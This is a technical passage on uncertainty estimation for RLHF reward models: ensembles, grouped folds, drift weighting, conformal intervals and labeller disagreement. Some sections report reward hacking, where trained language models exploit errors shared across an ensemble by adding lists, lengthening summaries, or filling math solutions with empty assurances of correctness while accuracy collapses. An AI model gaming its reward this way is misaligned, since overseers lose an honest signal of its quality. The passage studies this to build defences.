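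Afrin and Shihab also tried using disagreement to choose training prompts for DPO. Over three paired runs, it beat random choice by an average of 0.023 on a separate judge's score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few to settle much. The ensemble supplied the labels in both arms, so training could pass on an error that its members shared but could not correct it.

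### Why optimisation finds shared errors

A shared error that affects one response in a hundred hardly changes a reward model's accuracy on a test set, but training a language model against the reward model can make such responses common. In the ideal solution described earlier, overrating a response by d multiplies its probability by exp(d/τ) before rescaling, where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting.

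Averaging the five sub-models' scores protects well against an error in one sub-model, but not at all against an error they all share. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses use a trick, such as stating a guess with great confidence, and are otherwise as good as the rest. If all five sub-models score these responses two points too high, their share rises from 1% to 36% when τ is 0.5, and to 97% when τ is 0.25. If only one sub-model makes this error, the average score is 0.4 points too high, and the share rises to only 2.2% when τ is 0.5.

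*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both points. The true reward lost by training on a flawed reward model depends on the exponential of the error divided by τ. As an ensemble grows, a language model trained on its average score converges to one trained on the average reward model. That is the ideal result if the average reward model is unbiased, but otherwise adding members only brings the language model closer to one trained on a biased reward.

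Researchers saw this in practice some years ago. For *Helping or Herding?*, a team at Google pretrained five versions of T5, an older language model, from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each of them five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. In one experiment, the reward models picked the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 assistant answers. A larger reward model then judged how often the pick beat an ordinary response from the same language model:

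| Three-billion-parameter reward models | Summaries | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Fold sub-models share their pretraining, so they are closer to the second row than the third. They differ in fine-tuning data as well as seed, but Gleave and Irving found that leaving out even half the data added little disagreement.

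Even the more varied ensembles didn't stop the language model from exploiting the reward, or "reward hacking". After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. According to the researchers, ensembles give useful estimates of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, and optimisation can lead the language model to produce responses on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

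Using different model families doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without showing it the answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be right. When they averaged the rewards from four evaluators, each from a different family, the reward rose more smoothly but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

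### Checks from outside the ensemble

The simplest outside check is a random sample of human labels. A team could take 200 random comparisons for which every sub-model predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer a particular response. If the predictions are right, people will choose that response about 180 times, give or take four. If they choose it only 150 times, the sub-models share an error, and the team can look for a pattern in the comparisons where people chose the other response. At $1 to $10 a label, this would cost $200 to $2,000. The test still works when people disagree somewhat, because it compares their choices with a predicted probability.

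The comparisons should come from the language model's current responses, because optimisation concentrates the errors there. The check also assumes that the new labellers don't share the original labellers' habits. If the original labellers preferred long answers because they were hurried, the new ones need more time. A sample of 200 would contain only about two examples of a problem that affects 1% of comparisons, so the check could easily miss rare errors.

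An exact verifier, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, avoids human habits. Using one on a small share of prompts can be enough. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer in 10% of its prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. But a verifier checks only what it was written to check, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. The team also has to assume that errors on verifiable tasks resemble errors elsewhere, though a reward model could judge arithmetic perfectly and still overrate confident medical advice.

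The third possibility is a model with a different origin, but the assumption that it makes different mistakes is often a poor one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The outside models best able to judge a reward model may therefore also be the least independent of it.

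Agreement from an outside model is therefore weak evidence that the sub-models are right, but disagreement is more useful. If all five sub-models score one response higher and a model built on a different base scores the other higher, a person should probably look at the comparison. The outside model might be wrong, but the spread of the sub-models would not have picked out that comparison. This rule is a suggestion that would need testing against random selection.

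Measuring the size of the shared error is harder, because the outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, has errors of its own. Subtracting the anchor's score from every judge's score adds the anchor's error to all the differences, where it looks like an error the judges share. In region 2, the mean's true error variance is 0.28, but an anchor with an independent error variance of 0.5 would make it appear to be 0.78 without changing the judges' disagreement. Afrin and Shihab used another reward model as the anchor when they estimated that four judges were worth 1.5 independent ones, so the true number could be higher.

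They solve this by using two anchors. They calculate the mean judge's error relative to each anchor, then take the covariance of the two results, which measures how far they vary together. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the anchors' errors cancel out and leave the true variance. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

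The result depends heavily on the assumption that the anchors' errors are independent of the judges' errors. If both anchors share the judges' mistake in region 1, perhaps because they all learned to score long answers higher, the mistake cancels out when the team subtracts the anchors' scores, and the calculation gives 0.02 instead of 0.92. This failure is dangerous because it makes a badly biased ensemble look almost perfect.

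Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate reward model. They also compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The two models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one must have been a poor measure of quality there.

Even with good anchors, proving that the shared error is small takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that allows for sampling error and tested it on pairs of responses to 80 mathematics problems. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, which made the guarantee useless. They calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. A program can check that many mathematical answers almost for free. On open-ended prompts, where people would have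 to supply at least one of the anchors, rating both responses in each pair would cost about $200,000 at a dollar per rating.

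## What happens when the labelled examples are not independent draws?

Random folds assume that the labelled examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. The examples must also be exchangeable with the inputs the model will be used on, so that any new input could just as easily have been one of the labelled ones. Engineers can arrange this by drawing simulation inputs at random, as Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*. Preference data seldom meet the condition. One prompt may appear in many comparisons, one labeller may judge hundreds of them, the language model changes while people are labelling its responses, and active selection deliberately picks unusual cases.

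### Several comparisons from one prompt

Suppose each prompt has ten comparisons and the team assigns comparisons to five folds at random. Each sub-model then trains on about eight of the ten comparisons for each prompt. The chance that all ten land in the same fold, leaving one sub-model without the prompt, is about one in two million. The spread in their predictions therefore reflects the loss of a few comparisons per prompt, but hardly reflects how the predictions would change if the team had collected different prompts.

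For a model that predicts an average of some numbers, the size of the error is easy to calculate. If each prompt supplies m numbers with a correlation of ρ, random folds underestimate the variance of the average by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7. A factor shared by all candidates wouldn't affect their ranking, but it often differs between them. If 100 comparisons about tax come from ten prompts and 100 about cooking come from 100 prompts, random folds give both topics about the same spread, although the average for tax has 3.7 times the variance.

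The remedy is to put all the comparisons from a prompt in the same fold. With thousands of prompts, this has almost no downside. The team also has to check for duplicate prompts. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reserved 24,806 comparisons for a final check, then removed 2,245 of them because their prompts also appeared in other parts of the data. Only 121 of these overlapped with the training set itself. Matching prompts by their text will still miss paraphrases, so a team might group them by embedding similarity instead.

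Splitting related examples between the training and test sets can badly inflate a classifier's score. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained small linear classifiers to tell from a language model's internal states which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper made two rows from every comparison, one for each order of the replies, and split the rows at random. Many test rows therefore repeated a comparison from the training set with the replies reversed, and the classifier scored 84.5%. The corrected score, with both rows kept on the same side of the split, is 61.5%.

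A second classifier judged each reply separately. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the comparison was in the training data with the opposite label. Because the two replies shared a conversation, the classifier tended to repeat the label it had seen and scored only 21.75%. The corrected figure is 54.9%. Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) also reports that its reward models improved after the researchers removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Since a leak may not produce a suspiciously good result, a team should check that no prompt appears in more than one fold.

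### How large the groups should be

Ecologists have the same problem with repeated observations of the same animals and places. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) describe a model that predicted the habitat choices of 43 elk from satellite tracking. The model seemed outstanding when each elk's positions were scattered over five random folds. Keeping each elk in a single fold lowered the model's measured performance and made the results vary more between folds. Also separating elk with overlapping ranges made no further difference, so grouping by individual elk was enough.

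A team could run a similar check on comparisons by grouping them by prompt, then by clusters of similar prompts, then by topic. If the held-out error stops rising, larger groups are probably unnecessary. But the error can also keep rising because holding out a large group removes every example of some kind from the training data, which forces the sub-models to extrapolate. Roberts and colleagues warn that this overestimates the error of a model that will only handle familiar cases. They recommend making groups no larger than necessary and distributing them so that each fold covers a similar range of inputs. A team that expects new topics after deployment does want to measure how well the model extrapolates.

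The grouping therefore determines what kind of doubt the spread measures. Take two invented comparisons. One is about a sick parrot, and the dataset contains nothing on animals. The other is about a rude joke, and the dataset contains plenty of jokes. The team trains five sub-models with topics kept whole, then another five with labellers kept whole:

| | Sick parrot | Rude joke |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with topics left out | 0.45, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 |
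| Spread | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
| Predictions with labellers left out | 0.70, 0.68, 0.73, 0.69, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.75, 0.65, 0.50, 0.70 |
| Spread | 0.0003 | 0.017 |

With topic folds, the parrot ranks far above the joke, because the prediction depends on which related topics the model has learned from. With labeller folds, the order reverses. The team should respond to the first result by labelling comparisons about animals, and to the second by hiring more people to judge jokes, since more judgements from the same people wouldn't resolve the uncertainty.

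Splitting folds by topic can exaggerate the uncertainty about well-covered topics, because each topic is missing from one sub-model's training data. The distance-based UP weights reduce this effect.

### Labellers who judge many comparisons

If 20 people each judge 500 comparisons and the comparisons are split into five random folds, every sub-model trains on about 400 judgements from each person. The spread between sub-models then can't show how much the reward model depends on which 20 people were hired. If the folds are split by labeller instead, each sub-model trains on judgements from only 16 of the 20, so the spread can reflect some of that dependence.

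For this purpose the sample is 20 people, however many comparisons they judge, so the estimated spread is imprecise. The folds can also make differences between labellers hard to separate from differences between topics. If two nurses judged all the medical comparisons and both are in the same fold, leaving out that fold removes the whole medical topic as well as the nurses. The team can avoid this by giving each topic to several labellers in different folds, but it has to plan this before ordering the labels and get an anonymous identifier for each labeller from the vendor.

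Research on personalised reward models already measures accuracy on new responses for users in the training data separately from accuracy on new users. *LoRe* (2025) reports both, and its new users first supply a few labelled examples. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also tests on held-out users, although some of its experiments used public reward models as stand-ins for people.

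Testing on new prompts and new labellers together takes more data. With five groups of each, the comparisons fall into 25 cells. To test on one cell, the team has to exclude from training every comparison that shares its group of prompts or its group of labellers. That leaves 16 cells, or 64% of the data, for training, and testing on every cell takes 25 models instead of five.

### Responses from a changing language model

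*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) explains that when a team repeatedly updates its language model and collects new comparisons, the current language model determines what the reward model learns from. Random folds mix old and new responses, so each held-out comparison has others from the same period in the training data. Responses the language model gives after its next update have no comparisons from their period in the training data.

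*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chatbot at Meta, shows how large the difference can be. Its researchers trained a series of reward models in late 2024, each on all the comparisons collected so far. On comparisons from fixed conversations, the accuracies were as follows:

| Latest batch in training | Accuracy on that batch | Accuracy on the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% |
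| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.7% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% |

On interactive conversations, accuracy on the next batch was only 50% to 55%. A team that mixed the batches and used random folds would probably have expected accuracy closer to the middle column than the last one.

Policy drift may not explain the whole gap. The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the three later batches, so its accuracy fell at once and then stayed level. Gradual drift would normally lower accuracy with each batch. The researchers suggest that each batch has relatively distinct preference patterns, which is a reason to keep batches whole even if the language model has barely changed.

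With time-ordered folds, the team trains on the first batch and tests on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. This measures how well the reward model will do on the next batch. But the early models have little data, and disagreement between a model trained on one batch and a model trained on five partly reflects how much data each had. The jackknife correction for overlapping folds also doesn't apply to time-ordered folds. For choosing which examples to label, it is probably better to leave out one batch at a time. Six weekly deliveries of equal size would give six sub-models, each trained on five batches. These sub-models can use later data to predict earlier batches, so their errors may understate the error on future batches.

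Weighting the old comparisons is an alternative to buying new ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight a comparison between responses a and b by

w = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)],

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and new language models give a response to that prompt. The reward model then concentrates on comparisons that the new language model would be likely to produce. Retraining the reward model in this way every so often led to better language models on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, with no new labels.

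These weights can become extreme. If the new model makes each token, or word fragment, 1% more likely, a response of 300 tokens becomes about 20 times as likely, and a comparison between two such responses gets a weight of nearly 400. The effective number of comparisons is roughly (Σw)² / Σw². If ten comparisons have a weight of 50 and another 990 have a weight of 0.5, the effective number is only about 39, even though there are 1,000 comparisons. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme but brings back some of the bias.

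The correction also assumes that the prompts come from the same source as before and that people would still make the same choice between the same two responses. It can't supply information about a kind of response that appears in none of the old comparisons. Only fresh labels on the current model's responses can do that.

### Examples chosen because they are difficult

Active selection fills the labelled set with cases that the model finds hard, so the average error on that set usually exaggerates the error on ordinary inputs. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving more weight to examples that were unlikely to be chosen. If a program draws M examples one at a time from a pool of N, the weight of the m-th is

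v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1],

where q_m is the probability with which the program picked that example at that draw. If every remaining example has an equal chance, all the weights are 1. The weighted average of the errors is an unbiased estimate of the average error on ordinary inputs, provided every remaining example has some chance at each draw.

Suppose a team wants to know a safety classifier's miss rate, the share of harmful messages that it fails to flag. The pool holds 100,000 messages, and the sub-models disagree on 10,000 of them. The program flips a fair coin before each draw to decide whether to take a message from the disputed group or from the rest, and people label 2,000 in all. A typical result would be:

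| | Disputed | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the pool | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Harmful messages in the pool | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Of these, missed by the classifier | 1,000 | 180 |
| Messages labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages among those labelled | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, missed by the classifier | 100 | 2 |

The true miss rate is 1,180 out of 3,800, or 31%. Without weights, the team would estimate 102 out of 220, or 46%. The formula gives disputed messages an average weight of 0.2 and the others an average weight of 1.8, because the program was nine times as likely to pick any particular disputed message. The weighted estimate is

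(100 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.8) / (200 × 0.2 + 20 × 1.8) = 23.6/76 = 31%.

This estimate is a ratio of two weighted totals, so it has a slight bias in small samples. Its main weakness is that a few heavily weighted messages have a large effect. If the classifier had missed five of the 20 harmful messages in the second group instead of two, the estimate would have been 38%. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 2,000 messages chosen at random. In this example, the selected labels are slightly better for measuring the miss rate, but only if the weights are used.

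A team that labels only the 2,000 messages with the highest acquisition scores can't make this correction, because the other 98,000 had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, or converting the scores into probabilities and drawing from those. The program has to record the probabilities during selection. Rules that skip near-duplicates make this harder, because they change the probabilities at every draw and reduce some to zero.

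In engineering, Pronzato and Rendas (2023), in *Validation of Machine Learning Prediction Models*, tested surrogates at inputs far from the existing design points. The plain average of the errors there was too high, and they found that weighting the errors correctly mattered more than exactly where they placed the test inputs.

It is less clear whether a team should use the weights in training. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the weights improved linear regression but made image-recognition neural networks perform about the same or slightly worse. Neural networks tend to fit their training examples too closely, which makes their training error too low, while active selection makes it too high. These biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second. A reward model with a linear final layer and plenty of comparisons may benefit from the weights, but a fully trained network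 probably won't, though neither experiment used preference data.

The simplest protection is a reserved sample that the team draws at random and never uses for training or selection. It needs no weights or record of probabilities, but it takes labels away from training and requires many labels when harm is rare. At the rate OpenAI found for self-harm, collecting 200 examples of it would take about 500,000 random labels. For comparisons, where every label is informative, a few hundred can be enough.

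A cheaper compromise is to include the random comparisons in the folds but measure error only on them, scoring each one with the sub-model that wasn't trained on it. This estimates the error of the sub-models rather than the master model, and the estimate becomes too optimistic if the team keeps using the same comparisons to choose its settings.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

The spread doesn't tell a team how often a prediction will be close to the label that a person gives. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to find out in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*. It requires numerical labels, such as ratings of how much better one response is than another. Let R_i be the size of the error that the sub-model without example i makes on that example, and s_i(x) its prediction for a new input x. With n examples, the jackknife+ interval runs from

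the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value of s_i(x) − R_i

to

the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value of s_i(x) + R_i.

(The brackets round down and up.) For any type of model, if the examples and the new input are exchangeable and the training procedure doesn't depend on the order of the data, the interval contains the new label with probability at least 1 − 2α. With α = 5%, the guarantee is 90%, though in practice the interval usually contains the label about 95% of the time.

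In the earlier example with simulation runs at 0, 1 and 3, the sub-models predict 2, 1 and 5 at x = 2, and their errors on the runs they left out are 3, 2 and 6. Subtracting each error from its prediction gives −1 all three times, and adding it gives 5, 3 and 11. With α = 25%, the interval runs from the smallest of these values to the largest, −1 to 11, with a guarantee of only 50%. That guarantee holds only if the engineer drew all the inputs at random from the same source, so it doesn't hold if the engineer chose x = 2 because the sub-models disagreed there.

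The ordinary jackknife interval, which adds a margin to both sides of the master model's prediction, has no such guarantee. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that the master model's errors aren't quite comparable to those of the sub-models, which set the margin, because the master model trains on one more example. Barber and colleagues construct a case in which the ordinary interval never contains the new label.

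CV+, the version for K folds, guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n). With 10,000 examples and α = 5%, this is 88.6%, and a more precise bound for five folds gives 89.9%. Cross-conformal prediction, an older method, tests each possible label separately. It keeps a label if the difference between that label and the sub-models' predictions isn't unusually large compared with their held-out errors. It has the same worst-case bound as CV+, but the range of labels it keeps can have gaps. An ordinary comparison has only two possible labels, A and B, so keeping both leaves the choice undecided.

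These intervals wouldn't necessarily improve the choice of labels. The errors R_i are the same for every new input, so the intervals' width varies between inputs only because the sub-models' predictions do. Jaber and colleagues made the width more informative by scaling the errors with kriging's standard deviation. The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but may not hold for each topic. It applies to the label a person would give, even if all the labellers share a bias.

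All four departures from independence void the guarantee. With many comparisons per prompt, the guarantee still holds for another comparison drawn at random from the same collection, but not for one from a new prompt. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) restores coverage for new groups by leaving out one whole group at a time. This requires the groups to be exchangeable, so a team would need to choose its prompts, or its labellers, as though at random.

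*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a weighted version of these methods for drift. It requires knowing how much more or less common each input has become, and it assumes that people still label the same input in the same way. Active selection is harder to correct because the labels already collected influence which inputs are chosen next. Ordinary drift weights assume that the new distribution doesn't depend on those labels. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) develops weights for when it does. Continuing to train sub-models from the previous round's parameters also breaks the requirement that the order of the examples doesn't matter.

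Reserving a random sample of ratings avoids most of these complications. In split conformal prediction, the team trains one reward model without the sample, measures its errors on the sample, and uses a high quantile of those errors as the margin. With 200 reserved ratings and α = 5%, the margin is the 191st smallest error, and the guarantee is a full 95%. The ratings should be of the current language model's responses, each to a different prompt, and should come from labellers typical of those whose judgements the reward model has to predict. After a substantial update to the language model, the team would need a new sample.

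## What happens when human judgement is noisy or changes abruptly?

Ben Salem and colleagues designed their method for deterministic simulations, where repeating a run gives the same output and a small change to the input usually changes the output only slightly. Human preferences meet neither condition, because two people can answer the same comparison differently and changing one digit in a response can reverse everyone's preference.

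### How often people disagree

People don't reliably agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but the groups were small enough that this gap could be chance.

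Suppose each person has a settled view of every comparison, and each of their answers independently matches that view with probability q. If a person judges the same comparison twice, the two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. Under this model, an agreement rate of 68% means that one answer in five is a mistake.

Different people disagree for other reasons too. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets that had several annotators per comparison:

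| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per comparison | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators preferred different responses | 39% | 24% |
| Annotators strongly preferred different responses | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The 39% and 24% figures exclude comparisons where nobody had more than a slight preference.

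*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that people agreed with GPT-4 59.7% of the time and with each other at a similar rate. Annotators could declare a tie when comparing two responses, so guessing would give 33% agreement. Agreement also seems to fall as responses improve. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and gave the same score 52.2% of the time. They agreed most about the worst responses and least about the best. A team that concentrates on strong responses should therefore expect noisier labels and a less accurate reward model there, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models match human ratings less closely when responses are of similar quality.

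### What one label leaves unsettled

In the earlier example, one label reduced the variance of a reward difference only from 4 to 2, and it would take nine labels to reduce it to 0.4. The engineering method gives a completed run zero variance, but doing the same for a labelled comparison would mean assuming that a second person's label could not change the prediction.

The distance weights also cause a problem at comparisons that already have labels, because they give no weight to the sub-model trained without that label. Suppose the other four sub-models give the recorded choice a 60% chance, and this one gives it 15%. An engineer would treat the 15% as a poor extrapolation, but with human labels it may mean that the recorded choice was a mistake that pulled the other four sub-models towards it. OpenAI's moderation team used the same kind of conflict to find labels worth rechecking. A team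 could use distance weights to choose new comparisons but ignore them when looking for old labels to check.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The information gain introduced earlier is one half of an exact decomposition. For a choice between two responses,

H(p̄) = average of H(p_k) + I,

where H is the entropy, p_k is sub-model k's prediction and p̄ is the average prediction. The last term, I, is the information gain, also called the mutual information between the person's choice and the identity of the sub-model.

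If we pick a sub-model at random and draw a choice from its prediction, H(p̄) is our uncertainty about the choice before we know which sub-model was picked, and the average of H(p_k) is our uncertainty once we know. The difference, I, is therefore also how much we would learn from the choice about which sub-model is right. The average of H(p_k) estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and I estimates epistemic uncertainty.

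Take ten sub-models and two comparisons:

| | All ten predict 0.5 | Five predict 0.05, five predict 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.49 |

In the first comparison, neither answer would favour one sub-model over another. In the second, if a person chooses the first response, the chance that the five sub-models that predicted 0.95 are right rises from 50% to 95%.

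The decomposition describes the sub-models' predictions, which may be wrong. When the sub-models all predict 0.5, the cause may be missing data instead of divided opinion, and collecting one label for each such comparison can't show which it is. If the order of the responses is random, people will choose the first about half the time in either case.

Collecting two labels per comparison can show whether a score near 0.5 reflects divided human judgement. The team could take 100 comparisons that all the sub-models score near 0.5 and show each one to two people. If people are evenly divided on each comparison, the two labels will match on about 50 of them, give or take five. If they match on 80, people are judging by something that the reward model hasn't learned.

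Fold sub-models also understate the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because they share most of their data. In the earlier example of pair A, five sub-models split three to two, yet the mutual information was only 0.021, or 3% of the total entropy. Multiplying by the jackknife factor of 4 raises this share to about 12%. The mutual information is therefore safer to use for ranking the comparisons than for estimating what share of the uncertainty more data could remove.

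### When to ask several people

If each answer is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. But three answers to one comparison cost about as much as one answer to each of three comparisons. In a reward model with a linear final layer, each answer adds p(1 − p)φφ' of information, whether or not the comparison is new. Spreading the answers over new comparisons adds about as much information in total and covers more features, so one label per comparison is a sensible default for training data.

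Unlike most training comparisons, test comparisons are worth labelling several times, because noisy labels distort the measured accuracy. If single labels are 80% right, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% would appear to be 74% accurate. With the majority vote of five such labels, it would appear to be 85% accurate. Noise also shrinks measured improvements, so a real gain of five points would appear as three with single labels and about 4.4 with five. Repeated labels are also worth buying for an unusual training comparison if the sub-models disagree about it and the pool contains nothing similar.

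A few repeated labels can't show whether people made mistakes or hold different views. Three people who share a view but make a mistake one time in five will split two to one in 48% of comparisons. Three people drawn from an evenly divided population will split that way in 75%, so a single split is weak evidence either way. Larger groups are more informative. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a pair of summaries on which 22 people divided eleven to eleven. If they had all shared one view and made a mistake one time in five, the chance of an even split would have been about one in 800.

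Asking the same people again a week later would usually take fewer labels. If both sides repeat their answers, the team has found a stable difference of opinion.

### Disagreements about values

Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied were of this stable kind. They read a sample from each dataset and recorded the causes, often more than one per comparison. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation were a factor in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which people may miss or weigh differently, were a factor in only 14% and 24%. More votes could help when the disagreement is about errors, but when it is about length they would only measure the split more precisely.

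Developers commonly record only the majority's choice, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 labels combined in this way and measured the average gap between its scores for the two responses. The gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 where most called a tie. The gap was therefore almost as large when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Fold sub-models trained on the same labels would probably show the same pattern, so low spread between them doesn't mean that people agree.

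A prediction near 50% also doesn't identify the comparisons on which annotators disagree. When MultiPref comparisons were ranked by closeness to 50%, a strongly divided one ranked above an agreed one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that learns from every annotator's answer and predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. It ranked the divided comparison higher 62% of the time and predicted preferences just as accurately, but a team relying on it would still miss many disputes.

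Once a team knows that a disagreement is about values, it should stop paying for more labels on it and decide how the reward model should handle it. For refusals, it could write a policy and ask annotators to apply that instead of their own preferences. For length or format, it could let users choose, or train the reward model to predict each group's preferences separately. If it wants one model of the whole population, it should keep every individual answer, so that the model learns to predict 60% from a 60–40 split.

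Using a model judge to label these cases would hide the disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref, and it picked a winner in 74% of the comparisons where people disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a response that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the judge favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

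### The case for near-ties and the case against

Zhao and Jun deliberately seek out comparisons between responses of almost equal quality. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly in every comparison in the pool. A simple version of their method scores each comparison by

(half the width of the plausible range) − |estimated reward difference|.

The score is how much the range's half-width would have to shrink before the range excluded zero. A comparison with an estimated difference of 3 and a half-width of 2 scores −1, so it comes after one with an estimated difference of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.6, which scores 0.5.

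This can provably save many labels. In the paper's example, each of d comparisons depends on a separate feature. The reward difference is 1 in all but one comparison, where it is a small number ε. A method that keeps narrowing the widest range needs labels in proportion to d/ε², because it treats every comparison as if it were the hard one. The paper's method needs labels in proportion to d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these quantities are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

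Zhao and Jun also tested the score on a public set of human comparisons, using a frozen language model with a linear final layer. Over 50 random splits, choosing comparisons by the score produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other rules. This is a better result for active selection than Gleave and Irving got on summaries, though it comes from one dataset. Each comparison had only one recorded label, so the test didn't show what happens when people disagree about a near-tie.

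Near-ties can take a very large number of labels to settle. When two responses differ in reward by 0.1, about 52.5% of people choose the better one, and it would take some 1,600 labels on that one comparison to be reasonably sure which it was. No number of labels would settle an exact tie, and the proof assumes that there are no exact ties. Zhao and Jun used up to 20,000 labels in a simulation with only 100 comparisons. Choosing comparisons purely by closeness to 50% did much worse in that simulation than the other methods, because it concentrated labels on a small group of hard comparisons and neglected the rest.

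Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, make the opposite case for DPO. If people are evenly divided between two responses, half the labels push the model towards one and half towards the other, so the pushes tend to cancel. Guo and colleagues generate several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the preference for every pair, and calculate the variance of those predictions. This "preference variance" measures how much the responses differ in quality, whereas spread measures how much the sub-models disagree about one pair. They prove that the size of DPO's update for a prompt is at most

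C × (preference variance)^(1/3),

where C depends on the language model and the length of its responses. For a given C, cutting the variance to an eighth halves the limit. A high variance permits a large update but doesn't guarantee one.

In one experiment, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance produced a better language model than training on all of them. UltraFeedback is a dataset of AI feedback, although Guo and colleagues describe its labels as human, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when human judgement is noisy.

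Near-ties help a reward model that must rank every pair correctly. Clear differences are more useful for DPO, which fits the earlier success of large-gap pairs and AERO's rule of skipping pairs that look close to even. A reward model that will guide reinforcement learning falls in between. Getting a near-tie wrong does little harm by itself, because the responses are almost equally good, but its label can still correct weights that matter for other pairs. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so with the same features, a near-tie carries about five times as much information as a comparison with a 95% favourite.

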